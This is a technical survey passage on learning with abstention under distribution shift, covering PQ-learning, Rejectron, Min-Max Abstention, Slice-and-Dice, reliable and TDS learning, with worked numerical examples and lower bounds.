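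In one example, an adversary faces a batch of m = 4,000 inputs, with d = 10 and a larger training sample. P is again uniform over a long list of integers, ten of which are positive. The adversary picks 200 negative integers that occur in the honest sample but not in the training data, and adds five positive integers that are also absent from the training data. It submits 19 copies of each of these 205 integers and fills the remaining 105 places with an input whose label is obvious. The learner cannot tell the 205 integers apart. If it rejects them, it rejects at least 200 of the 4,000 honest inputs, or 5%. If it answers 0, it errs on 95 of the 4,000 submitted inputs, or 2.4%, and if it answers 1, it errs on 3,800 of them, or 95%.

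A service that processes a few thousand inputs at a time may therefore gain little from a training set of many millions. It could collect larger batches, but this would delay its results. When test inputs are drawn independently from a fixed Q, it is less clear how many unlabelled inputs are needed. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a lower bound of order √(1/n) + 1/m can be proved, which would make a small test sample much less limiting than it is against an adversary.

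### Limits on efficient learners

All these lower bounds hold even for learners with unlimited computing power, and efficient learners face further limits. An intersection of two halfspaces gives one label to inputs on the chosen side of both of two flat boundaries and the other label to the rest. If inputs have D coordinates, this class has a VC dimension of order D, so on the order of D/ε² examples are enough in principle, up to logarithmic factors.

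Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, prove a much stronger lower bound for statistical-query learners, which see the data only through estimates of averages. Most known learning algorithms can be written this way. These learners need either exponentially many estimates or estimates accurate to within D^(−c/ε²) for some constant c. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² samples, so reaching that accuracy takes a number of samples that grows as D to a power of order 1/ε². In the earlier lower bound, the exponent was only of order log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. The new bound holds even when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which usually makes learning easier.

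### Noisy labels

The bounds so far assume that some rule in the class fits every label. Under Massart noise, the relabelling method from the previous section restores the guarantee with ε* only slightly larger, but it needs an extra noisy sample whose size grows as n². If N is the total number of labelled examples, error and rejection therefore fall only as N^(−1/4), so halving both takes about 16 times as many labels. Goldwasser and colleagues do not show that this many labels are necessary.

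Random noise becomes harmless with enough data because the true rule still beats all others, but the situation is worse if no rule in the class is fully correct. Goldwasser and colleagues study a semi-agnostic setting, in which some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, and the learner knows η. They prove that for some classes the expected sum of error and rejection is at least √(η/8), regardless of the amount of data. This lower bound is about 3.5% for η = 1%, and it falls below 1% only when η is below 0.08%.

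The proof uses rules that each assign the label 1 to a single integer. For η = 1%, the integers from 1 to 14 each have a probability of 0.5% in training, and the integer 15 has the remaining 93%. All training labels are 0. The test distribution is uniform over the first 14 integers, and one of these, chosen at random, now has label 1. The rule for this integer makes no test errors and errs on only 0.5% of training inputs, so the assumption holds. But the training data don't help identify this integer, however large the sample. Rejecting all 14 integers means rejecting 7% of the training distribution, and answering 0 on all of them gives an error rate of 1/14, or about 7%. This is twice the general floor, which is slightly loose here.

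Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit if its artificial data set contains fewer copies of each training input. Let Λ be the number of copies, which was n + 1 in the realizable setting. Both h and the best rule f may err on a fraction η of the training sample, so they can disagree on up to 2η of it. The algorithm penalizes f for these disagreements when it looks for alternatives to h, so it can stop while h and f still disagree on a fraction 2Λη + ε of the test inputs, all of them accepted. With fewer copies, an alternative may also disagree with h on a training input, but only if it disagrees with h on at least Λ accepted test inputs. Rejectron therefore rejects at most a fraction 1/Λ of its training inputs. Errors of order Λη and rejections of order 1/Λ balance when Λ is about 1/√η.

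The constants are again large. With η = 1% and unlimited data, the theorem bounds the error rate at 30% and the rejection rate at 57%, while the lower bound on their sum is only 3.5%. Noise also complicates the choice of a concept class, because a richer class may contain a better rule, which lowers √η, but its larger VC dimension raises √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ-learning may be especially hard in applications where machine learning cannot achieve a low error rate to begin with.

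### Training errors cost more than test errors

Later work states the effect of noise more precisely. Let λ be the smallest possible sum of a rule's training error and its test error, over all rules in the class. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) treats both the error and the rejection rate as functions of λ. Its error guarantee is of order λ divided by the permitted rejection rate. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, split λ into its two parts, λ_train and λ_test, which are the training error and the test error of the rule with the smallest sum. If the learner may reject up to a fraction ρ of training inputs, their bound on the error rate is

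λ_test + (1/ρ)·(λ_train + the lowest training error of any rule in the class) + ε.

The paper uses η for the rejection rate, which is ρ in this formula, so the η in its factor 1/η is not the noise rate η of Goldwasser and colleagues.

The factor comes from how much more probable an input can be in testing than in training. Even the previous section's selection rule for a learner that knows P and Q exactly accepts inputs that are up to 1/ρ times as probable in testing as in training, so mistakes on them can become 1/ρ times as frequent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues enforce a weaker version of this limit with a filtering algorithm, which requires a known and well-behaved training distribution. The best rule's test errors are not multiplied by this factor because λ_test already measures them on the test distribution.

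Suppose ρ is 10%. If the best rule makes no training errors and errs on 1% of test inputs, the error bound is 1% + ε. If it instead makes no test errors but errs on 1% of training inputs, and no rule does better in training, the bound is 20% + ε. Cleaning the training labels can therefore lower the bound far more than one would expect from the size of λ alone.

Klivans and colleagues note that a small change to the 14-integer construction makes the factor unavoidable in general. No learner that rejects at most ρ can guarantee an error below order λ/ρ, even with unlimited data and time. Suppose the training distribution gives probability λ to each of 2ρ/λ integers, one of which will have label 1 in testing. The learner can reject only half of them, so it accepts the altered one about half the time, and that integer makes up a fraction λ/(2ρ) of the test distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues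 leave open whether a learner could do better for particular classes and training distributions, even with unlimited computing time.

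## Abstaining at a fixed price per input

PQ-learning bounds errors and abstentions separately, so it doesn't specify how many abstentions are worth accepting to avoid one error. Chow's model does this by assigning a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and α to an abstention, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, ten abstentions have the same total loss as one error, and a learner that always abstains has a loss of 0.1 per input.

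If the learner knows the probability of each label for a given input, the best strategy is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss exceeds the price (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with two labels and a price of α = 0.2, the classifier answers 1 if the probability of label 1 is above 0.8, answers 0 if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. With two labels, the classifier never abstains if the price is above 1/2, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

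Estimating these probabilities requires training data near the input, but an adversary can choose inputs far from all training data. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023), which studies abstention when the output is a number, warns that noise estimates may be unreliable in such regions. Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, keep Chow's price but replace the expected loss with the worst-case loss over all rules that fit the training data.

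### Min-Max Abstention

The setting is again transductive and realizable, with n training inputs, n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a classifier h from an ERM. For each test input the learner chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining. If g were the true rule, the average cost would be

cost(g, a) = (1/n)·Σᵢ [ α·aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·1{g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if g and h disagree on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Min-Max Abstention, chooses the probabilities a that minimize the largest value of cost(g, a) over all g in the version space V.

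Every quantity in this problem is known. The training data determine V and h, the test inputs are given, and α is fixed. The true rule f and the distributions P and Q don't appear in it. Since f belongs to V, the actual loss can't exceed the worst case that the learner has computed.

In the intervals example, this differs from abstaining wherever the label is uncertain. Suppose all 10,000 training points are negative, h predicts 0 everywhere, and one gap holds 2,000 of the 10,000 test inputs while no other gap holds more than ten. Every test input has an uncertain label, and abstaining on all of them gives a loss of 0.1 per input. Accepting all of them could give a loss of 0.2 per input, if the true interval covers the crowded gap. Abstaining only in the crowded gap gives a total loss of 200 from abstentions and at most ten from errors elsewhere, because the true interval fits inside a single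 gap. That is at most 0.021 per input, and Min-Max Abstention does at least as well in the worst case.

With thresholds, a single rule can contradict h on every uncertain input, so abstention is worthwhile more often. In the earlier example, where only one of ten test points was in the gap, Rejectron accepted that point. At α = 0.1, Min-Max Abstention rejects it, because abstaining adds 0.01 to the average loss and accepting could add 0.1.

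### Solving it with an ERM

For given probabilities a, the learner must find the rule in V with the highest cost. A version of Rejectron's label-flipping method does this with one ERM call. The artificial data set contains 4n² copies of each training input with its correct label, and about 3n(1 − aᵢ) copies of each test input xᵢ with the opposite of h's label. The training copies again ensure that the returned rule belongs to V. The varying number of test copies gives more weight to disagreements with h on inputs that the learner is more likely to accept.

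The outer problem is to choose a to minimize the worst-case cost. For any fixed g the cost is linear in a, so its maximum over all g is convex and standard methods can minimize it. Kalai and Kanade use the ellipsoid algorithm, which tries a vector a, finds the worst rule g for it, and discards the vectors that cost more than a against g, since their worst-case cost must also be higher. After polynomially many ERM calls, the result is within 1/n of the optimum.

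### The guarantee against an adversary

Suppose again that a white-box adversary alters any number of inputs in an honest sample z. Let D be the largest fraction of z on which h disagrees with any rule in V. Kalai and Kanade's central lemma bounds the learner's average loss by α times the fraction of inputs altered, plus D. Ignoring the 1/n from inexact minimization, the proof has three steps.

1. The true rule f is in V, so the actual cost is at most the worst-case cost of the chosen abstentions.
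2. The learner has minimized the worst-case cost, so it is no higher than the worst-case cost of abstaining on exactly the altered inputs.
3. Abstaining on exactly those inputs costs α times the altered fraction, plus any errors on the rest. The rest are honest inputs, so the errors make up at most a fraction D.

The learner never has to find out which inputs the adversary altered, as long as abstaining on them is an available choice.

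The adversary has no influence on D, which depends only on the two samples from P. The random-split argument from Rejectron's proof bounds it, applied here to fewer than (2n)^(2d) pairs of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost is therefore at most

α·(fraction of inputs altered) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

for all possible test sets at once. Choosing h and the abstentions together, instead of fitting h first, would roughly halve the second term. Fitting h first has the practical advantage that the method can be added to a classifier that already exists.

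### The guarantee for a test distribution

If the test inputs are independent draws from a distribution Q, chance takes the adversary's place, and the expected fraction of altered inputs is the total variation distance. The expected cost is at most

α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000, α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.02 + 0.0036, or about 0.024. A learner that abstained on 20% of the test inputs and mislabelled 0.36% would reach it.

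The distance can overstate the difficulty. In the earlier example where Q is P restricted to half of its inputs, the first term is 0.05, although accepting everything would at most double the error. Kalai and Kanade prove a refined bound that accounts for such cases. For any k ≥ 1, the first term becomes α times the probability mass by which Q exceeds k times P, and the second term is multiplied by k. With k = 2, the first term is zero and the bound is 0.0073. The algorithm doesn't need to know k, because the bound holds for the best value.

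The same expected cost applies to future inputs from Q. To handle a new input, the learner replaces one of the test inputs with it, runs Min-Max Abstention again and abstains with the resulting probability. This is much slower than Rejectron, which only evaluates its stored rules.

### Comparison with PQ-learning

Suppose an adversary alters 20% of the test set, with d, n and α as before and δ = 0.05. Min-Max Abstention has a loss of at most 0.024. Rejectron's balanced guarantee allows up to 5.9% errors and 25.9% rejections, a loss of 0.085 at α = 0.1. Lowering its tolerance to 1.9%, about the best choice for this α, reduces the bound to 0.058. For future inputs from Q, the PQ bound allows an error rate of 20% and a rejection rate of 30%, a loss of 0.23, which is more than twice the loss from rejecting everything.

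The second term of the new bound shrinks as d/n, as in ordinary learning, even though no PQ-learner can beat √(d/n) for every class. The rates differ because the two models count rejections differently. In the lower-bound example, a PQ-learner incurs a loss of about √(d/n) whether it rejects the doubtful inputs or accepts them. With a fixed loss per rejection, rejections count only under Q, and the term α·TV(P, Q) already accounts for them.

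This allowance also makes the bound uninformative unless P and Q overlap substantially. In the earlier lower-bound example, with 8,000 training inputs and Q concentrated on 800 of 64,000 integers, the distance between P and Q is almost 0.99. At α = 0.1, the bound is about 0.135, which is higher than the loss from rejecting everything.

Fixed-price guarantees nevertheless imply PQ-type ones. Kalai and Kanade mix a small share λ of Q into P to form the test distribution and set α = λ/(1 − λ). Rejections of ordinary inputs and errors on Q then both contribute to the cost with weight λ, so the cost is at least λ·(rej_P + err_Q). The mixture is within distance λ of P, so the cost is also at most αλ plus a term of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by λ gives

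rej_P + err_Q ≤ α + (a term of order d/n)/λ

in expectation, and a λ of order √(d/n) brings both parts to that order. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and λ = 0.08, using half of each sample as their construction does, the sum is at most about 17%. In the other direction, a PQ guarantee bounds the cost by α·TV(P, Q) plus a term of order √(d/n), so it can't recover the faster rate.

### Average cost and bad luck

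The bound for Q is on the expected cost. A bound that holds with high probability must be larger by a term of order α/√n. To see why, suppose there are two possible inputs, and that P always produces the first while Q produces each half the time. The training data then contain no information about the second input's label, so if α is below 1/2, the learner can do no better than abstain on every copy of it. The expected cost is α/2, but the number of copies varies by about √n between test sets, so the cost varies by an amount of order α/√n.

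For n = 100,000 and α = 0.1, α/√n is 0.0003, far below the 0.0036 in the worked example. With d = 10, α/√n becomes the larger of the two at around 28 million inputs. The adversarial bound needs no such term because it uses the number of inputs actually altered.

### Linear regression

The same approach works when the output is a number. In Kalai and Kanade's version, inputs are vectors of length at most 1, labels lie between −1 and 1, and the expected label is a linear function f of the input. The loss on an accepted input is the squared difference between the expected label and the prediction, (f(x) − h(x))². At α = 0.01, abstaining adds the same loss as a prediction that is off by 0.1.

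Because the labels are noisy, the learner considers all linear functions whose predictions are close to those of h on the training inputs, rather than only those that match the labels exactly. Label flipping doesn't work here, and maximizing a squared error is intractable in general. For linear functions, however, this maximization is a Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem, in which a quadratic function is optimized under two ellipsoid constraints, and it can be solved in polynomial time. The whole algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time without an ERM oracle. Its expected cost is at most α·TV(P, Q) plus a constant times log(n)/√n, and the number of dimensions affects only the running time.

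### Setting the price

α is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. If each abstention leads to a second medical test for $40 and a wrong diagnosis costs $2,000, α is 0.02. But the two costs may have no common unit, as Franc and colleagues point out. *MOBA* (2019), which proposes an abstention model for two-class problems, notes that costs are hard to estimate, usually differ between the classes and sometimes change over time.

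The method is easy to adapt when the penalty for a mistake depends on the class. The prediction of h on each test input determines the penalty for a mistake there, so the learner can weight the flipped copies accordingly.

If the right price is unclear, an operator can instead limit the error among accepted inputs or set a minimum share of inputs to accept. Franc and colleagues compare these two formulations with a fixed price. When the probabilities are known, all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which abstains when the expected error cost exceeds a threshold. The operator can therefore adjust the price to meet a target, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the price implicitly controls the rejection rate.

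With Min-Max Abstention, the operator can try several values of α on the same unlabelled batch and keep one that gives an acceptable number of abstentions. Raising α never increases that number. D does not depend on α, so the bound holds for all values at once, and trying several doesn't weaken the adversarial guarantee.

### When abstentions become more expensive

With a fixed price, every abstention costs the same, which is unrealistic if rejected inputs go to people with limited time. Suppose an adversary alters 20,000 of 100,000 inputs and the learner rejects all 20,000. At α = 0.1, these rejections add 0.02 to the average cost. If reviewers can handle only 5,000 cases at that price and delays raise the cost of the other 15,000 to 0.5 each, the rejections add 0.08. The learner may also have rejected many inputs that it should have accepted at the higher price.

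Online platforms face this problem when they moderate posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticize the common practice of sending a post to reviewers whenever its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. This overloads reviewers in busy periods and leaves mistakes uncorrected in quiet periods, when reviewers have time to catch them. Their algorithm sends a post for review only if the expected loss from relying on the classifier exceeds a penalty for delay, which grows with the number of similar posts already waiting.

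*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) derives the optimal policy for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The model should answer only if its accuracy at the current confidence level reaches a threshold that depends on the backlog. In a simple case, the experts finish one question per round with probability μ, and each waiting question adds c to the loss per round. The expected loss from clearing a queue of b questions is then c·b(b + 1)/(2μ), so adding a question increases it by c·(b + 1)/μ. With c = 0.001 and μ = 0.5, this increase is 0.002 for the first question, 0.1 for the fiftieth and 1 for the five-hundredth, the same as the loss from an error.

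Min-Max Abstention can handle a rising price if the operator knows in advance how the total cost depends on the number of abstentions. The proof of the adversarial lemma compares the learner's choice with abstaining on exactly the altered inputs, which doesn't require a constant price. The first term of the bound becomes the cost of abstaining on all the altered inputs, which is 0.08 in the example above. The optimization remains convex as long as each further abstention costs at least as much as the one before. But if unreviewed cases carry over to the next batch, an attack on one batch raises the price of abstaining in the next, and a guarantee for a single batch doesn't cover that increase.

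## What the computation requires: one-sided learners and their equivalence to PQ-learning

Rejectron is efficient only if the learner has an efficient ERM, an algorithm that finds the rule with the fewest errors. Klivans and colleagues point out that finding this rule is NP-hard even for very simple classes. An efficient ERM for such a class would make every problem in NP efficiently solvable, which most researchers believe is impossible.

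The difficulty arises when no classifier in the class fits every label. Consider halfspaces, which label inputs on one side of a flat boundary 1 and those on the other side 0. Linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits every label if one exists. Otherwise, the learner has to choose which labels to get wrong, and in high dimensions there are enormously many ways to do this. Rejectron routinely produces such data because it gives each accepted test input the opposite of its predicted label, even when the input lies among training inputs that carry the predicted label.

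A learner is agnostic if it nearly matches the best rule in the class on data that no rule fits perfectly. For some classes, efficient agnostic learners exist when the inputs follow one known distribution, such as a Gaussian. Rejectron can't rely on such a learner in place of a full ERM, even when P is Gaussian, because its artificial data set mixes inputs from P with inputs from Q. Since Q is arbitrary, the mixture need not follow any known distribution, so the agnostic learner's guarantee doesn't cover it.

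Ordinary learning without noise is much easier. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys what efficient algorithms can do in this setting, which Valiant introduced in 1984. For every P and every f in C, a PAC learner must return a classifier that probably has small error on P, in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of input coordinates. Halfspaces have efficient PAC learners. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) found evidence that PQ-learning is harder than PAC learning but easier than agnostic learning.

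### Learners with one-sided guarantees

Their answer uses reliable learning, which Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced in 2012 for applications where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. A mail filter, for example, should almost never delete a genuine message, even if more spam gets through. Rivest and Sloan use "reliable" differently, for a learner that never errs.

In this model, inputs and labels come together from a single distribution D, and the labels may contain arbitrary noise. The learner has no second distribution and no option to abstain. A false positive is an input with label 0 that the classifier labels 1, and a false negative is the reverse. Let false⁺ and false⁻ be their probabilities under D. A positive reliable learner for C returns, for every D and with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier g with

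false⁺(g) ≤ ε and false⁻(g) ≤ opt₊ + ε.

Here opt₊ is the lowest false-negative rate of any rule in C that makes no false positives. The definition assumes that C contains the rule that labels everything 0, so at least one such rule exists. A negative reliable learner has the same guarantee with false positives and false negatives swapped. A class is reliably learnable if it has efficient learners of both kinds.

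Suppose the inputs are the integers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, their labels in order are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and C is the class of thresholds. An ERM puts the threshold at 4 and makes one error, a false positive at 6. For small ε, a positive reliable learner can't return that rule. It has to label 6 and everything below it 0, which misses the positives at 4 and 5, so opt₊ is 20%.

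Kalai, Kanade and Mansour proved that reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning. In practice, a developer can approximate a positive reliable learner with a standard classifier by weighting the negative examples much more heavily, or by answering 1 only where the classifier is most confident.

### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses reliable learners instead of an ERM to PQ-learn a class. Like Rejectron, it first trains a classifier and then determines where that classifier should abstain.

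1. Train an ordinary classifier c on the labelled examples from P.
2. Slice the input space into the part where c answers 0 and the part where it answers 1.
3. In the first part, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of inputs from P, with their true labels. The other half consists of the test inputs in this part that the algorithm still accepts, all with the label 1.
4. Run a positive reliable learner on these data, and reject every input in this part that the resulting rule labels 1.
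5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a new rule flags less than a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs in this part, or until the part holds at most a fraction ε of Q.
6. Treat the second part in the same way, with the labels exchanged and a negative reliable learner.

If a part contains less than a fraction ε of P, the algorithm simply rejects all of it.

Kalai and Kanade use a four-point example to show why the algorithm must first partition the space. Let C be the halfspaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. P is uniform over a vector u and its opposite −u, and Q is uniform over u, −u, v and −v, where v points in some other direction. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so a learner must reject v and −v. It must also keep u and −u, which make up all of P. But any line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no single halfspace in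 C can flag both for rejection.

Now suppose c labels u and v as 1, and −u and −v as 0. The part where c outputs 0 contains only −u and −v. Half of the artificial data set there is −u with label 0, a quarter is −u with label 1, and a quarter is −v with label 1. A rule without false positives must label −u as 0, and the best such rule labels −v as 1. The algorithm therefore rejects −v and keeps −u, and it flags nothing more in the next round. By symmetry, it rejects v and keeps u in the other part.

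Slicing also solves the earlier problem with thresholds, where four test points lay in a gap with training points on both sides. In the part that h labels 0, all the training points are left of the gap, so a single threshold just above 3 separates them from the four test points.

Every test input in a part gets the same artificial label, so the contradictions all involve that label. In the part where c outputs 0, a rule may contradict as many of the artificial 1s as it must, but almost none of the 0s. Rejectron flips 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s in the same data set, so its contradictions involve both labels and it needs an ERM.

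### Why it works

Where c answers 0, an error is an accepted input whose true label is 1. The true rule f makes no false positives on the artificial data, because it agrees with the labels of all the inputs from P and an input labelled 1 can't be a false positive. So opt₊ is at most the false-negative rate of f, and the learner's rule must flag nearly as many of the remaining test inputs as f does. If the learner's rule flags less than a fraction ε/2 of them, f flags at most a fraction ε. The inputs f flags are exactly the ones c mislabels, so few errors remain when the algorithm stops.

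The inputs from P keep their true labels because the classifier c may be wrong on a few of them, and those few have label 1. If the algorithm relabelled them 0, f would have false positives and might no longer be a candidate.

Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so there are at most M = (2/ε)·ln(1/ε) rounds. The algorithm runs the reliable learner with accuracy ε/(2M) on artificial data, half of which comes from P. The inputs that each rule flags but c correctly labels 0 therefore make up at most a fraction ε/M of P. Over all rounds, the algorithm rejects at most a fraction ε of P in this way, plus possibly inputs on which c errs.

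The running time is polynomial, but the constants are large. To guarantee 1% errors and 1% rejections, the procedure in Kalai and Kanade's proof runs with ε = 0.25% in each part. Each part can take up to about 4,800 rounds, and in each round the reliable learner may make a false positive on only about one input in four million. At the same 1% tolerance, Rejectron needs at most 99 alternative rules.

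Kalai and Kanade expect Slice-and-Dice to be easy to implement with standard classifiers, but the error bound is then harder to trust. The bound depends on the reliable learner finding a distinguishing rule whenever a good one exists. If a standard classifier fails to find one, the algorithm may stop early and accept inputs that it mislabels.

### From PQ-learning back to reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ-learner for a class yields an efficient reliable learner for it. So no weaker learner could replace the reliable one in general.

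Suppose we have noisy labelled data from D and want a classifier with almost no false positives. We give the PQ-learner the inputs labelled 0 as its training sample and the inputs labelled 1, without their labels, as its test sample. The training sample has no noise, because every label is 0 and every rule without false positives fits it. Let c* be the best of these rules, with a false-negative rate of opt₊. Then c* can serve as the true rule for the PQ-learner, even though it is unknown. The new classifier g outputs 0 where the PQ-learner outputs 0, and 1 where the PQ-learner outputs 1 or abstains.

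False positives of g are training inputs that the PQ-learner rejects or labels 1, and both are rare. The learner mixes training inputs into the test sample, as before, to keep errors on the training distribution low too. A false negative of g is a test input that the PQ-learner labels 0. Either c* also labels it 0, which happens with probability at most opt₊, or the PQ-learner has made one of its few errors on Q.

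In the example with ten integers, the training sample contains 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the test sample contains the remaining integers. Since 6 has label 0, every consistent threshold also labels 4 and 5 as 0, so a PQ-learner can safely output 0 on both. The labels of 7 to 10 are uncertain, so it abstains on them. Replacing the abstentions with 1s gives exactly the rule required of the positive reliable learner.

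### Parities and conjunctions

The equivalence lets us compare PQ-learning with other tasks. The example of parities suggests that PQ-learning is easier than agnostic learning. A parity rule labels a string of d bits 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, adds their labels in the same way. For example, if 1100 has label 1 and 0110 has label 0, their sum 1010 must have label 1.

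Kalai and Kanade's PQ-learner for parities labels every string that is a sum of training inputs and rejects all others. Gaussian elimination quickly checks whether a string is such a sum and, if so, computes its label. The learner makes no errors, whatever Q is, and doesn't need the test inputs for training. It also rejects few inputs from P, because among n + 1 strings of d bits, at most d can fail to be sums of the others. The symmetry argument used for intervals then shows that the average rejection rate is at most d/(n + 1), which is just under 1% for d = 100 bits and n = 10,000 training examples.

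This method fails when the labels are even slightly noisy. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 50 labels is correct only 50.0007% of the time. The best methods for learning parity with noise, as this problem is called, are far slower. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which needs 2^(O(d/log d)) examples and runs in time polynomial in that number. An agnostic learner for parities would have to solve this problem, and several cryptographic systems are secure only if it is hard.

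The example of conjunctions suggests that PQ-learning is harder than PAC learning. A conjunction labels an input 1 if the input meets every condition on a list, such as "smoker and over 60". A DNF formula labels an input 1 if the input satisfies at least one of several conjunctions, called the formula's terms. Conjunctions are easy to PAC-learn, but nobody has found an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas since Valiant posed the problem in 1984.

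An efficient positive reliable learner for conjunctions could be used to learn DNF formulas efficiently. Suppose a DNF formula with 20 terms labels half of all inputs 1. None of its terms makes a false positive, and at least one covers at least a twentieth of the positive inputs. The reliable learner must do almost as well as that term, so its classifier is right on nearly all the negatives and at least about a twentieth of the positives. Its overall accuracy is therefore at least about 52.5%, slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a standard technique that repeats the procedure on reweighted data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote, can raise this to high accuracy.

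Here, avoiding false positives is hard, but avoiding false negatives is easy. To avoid false negatives, a learner can require every condition that all the positive examples meet, which is easy to compute. Slice-and-Dice needs both kinds of reliable learning because c can make both kinds of error.

The gap between reliable and agnostic learning appears elsewhere too. Kanade and Thaler found in 2014 that reliable learning of majority rules on d bits takes time exponential in about √d, whereas the known agnostic learners needed time exponential in d.

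### Rejecting the whole test set

A coarser form of abstention might be easier. In TDS learning (testable learning with distribution shift), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced in 2024, the learner either accepts the entire test set or rejects all of it. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and with high probability it must meet two conditions:

- If it accepts, it returns a classifier whose error rate on Q is at most ε.
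- If P and Q are equal, it accepts.

The second condition applies only when the training and test distributions are identical. If 5% of a hospital's scans come from a new machine, a TDS learner may refuse the whole batch, whereas a PQ-learner must accept most of the ordinary scans.

A PQ-learner can serve as a TDS learner. It runs and estimates the fraction of Q on which it abstains. If that fraction is above 2ε, it rejects the whole test set. Otherwise it accepts and answers 0 wherever it would have abstained, which gives an error rate of at most about 3ε. When P and Q are equal, it abstains on at most an ε fraction of Q, so it accepts.

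Klivans and colleagues proved the converse in May 2026. Any efficient TDS learner that works for every P and Q yields an efficient PQ-learner for the same class, so PQ-learning, TDS learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

The construction first runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier has low error on all of Q and doesn't need to reject any inputs. If the learner often rejects, it can tell batches of m inputs from Q apart from batches from P, which it nearly always accepts. Suppose m = 1,000, and the learner accepts 99% of batches from P but only 59% of batches from Q. Replacing the inputs of a P-batch with Q-inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance probability by 40 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.04 percentage points or more. Fixing suitable values for the other 999 inputs and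 inserting a new input x in that position gives a test for single inputs, in which the learner is slightly more likely to accept if x comes from P than if it comes from Q.

Such a weak distinguisher is nearly useless alone. Ordinary boosting would strengthen it by reweighting the inputs and rerunning the TDS learner, but the learner might accept the reweighted data. It would then return a classifier that is accurate on those data but possibly poor on Q, and boosting could not continue without a new distinguisher.

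Klivans and colleagues therefore divide the input space into regions instead of changing the weights. Each input passes through a network of nodes, arranged in levels. At each node, the algorithm considers P and Q restricted to the inputs that arrive there and takes one of three actions:

- If inputs from P almost never arrive, it rejects everything at that node. If inputs from Q almost never arrive, it accepts everything, since errors there hardly matter.
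- If the TDS learner accepts the restricted data, it accepts the inputs and uses the learner's classifier for them.
- If the TDS learner rejects, it builds a new weak distinguisher and uses it to send each input left or right to the next level.

Inputs from P drift to the right and inputs from Q drift to the left. The drift is of order 1/m per level, while the random variation after t levels is of order √t, so the drift needs on the order of m² levels to exceed it. At the last level, the algorithm accepts the inputs on the right and rejects those on the left. Both the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are then of order ε.

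This reduction is theoretical and would be impractical to run. For m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, it needs about 4.6 million levels, even ignoring the constant factor, and up to ten trillion nodes. It also requires a TDS learner that works for all training distributions. If P is Gaussian, its restriction to the inputs at one node is usually not Gaussian, so the reduction can't continue with a learner designed for Gaussian data. The equivalence does hold for learners that assume a property every restriction of P inherits, such as a minimum distance between the inputs and the true boundary.

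### Halfspaces and membership queries

For halfspaces, the equivalence shows that giving up the option to abstain on individual inputs doesn't make learning easy. TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning of intersections of Θ(1/ε) halfspaces. No polynomial-time algorithm is known even for intersections of two. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first 2^(o(n))-time algorithm for two halfspaces in n dimensions, with an exponent of √n times a power of log n.

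An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces would lead to an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas even if it required a gap between the inputs and the boundary, which often makes halfspaces easier to learn. This is because a conjunction of conditions on n bits is a halfspace, and no string of bits lies very close to its boundary.

Klivans and colleagues avoid the hardness by giving the learner membership queries, which return the label of any input it chooses. The learner must make all its queries before it sees the test inputs, since otherwise it could query their labels. This gives a polynomial-time PQ-learner for halfspaces that works for every P and Q.

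The algorithm first adds a constant coordinate to every input so that the boundary passes through the origin. The true rule then depends only on the sign of w·x, where w is an unknown unit vector. To estimate w, the learner draws random points from a Gaussian, asks for their labels, negates the points labelled 0 and averages the results. The components perpendicular to w cancel out, so the average is close to w.

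Suppose the estimate ŵ is within a distance γ/3 of w. Then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for any input x of length 1. If the learner accepts x exactly when |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3, then ŵ·x and w·x have the same sign for every accepted x, so the learner makes no errors. It also accepts every input with |w·x| ≥ γ, meaning those at least γ from the boundary.

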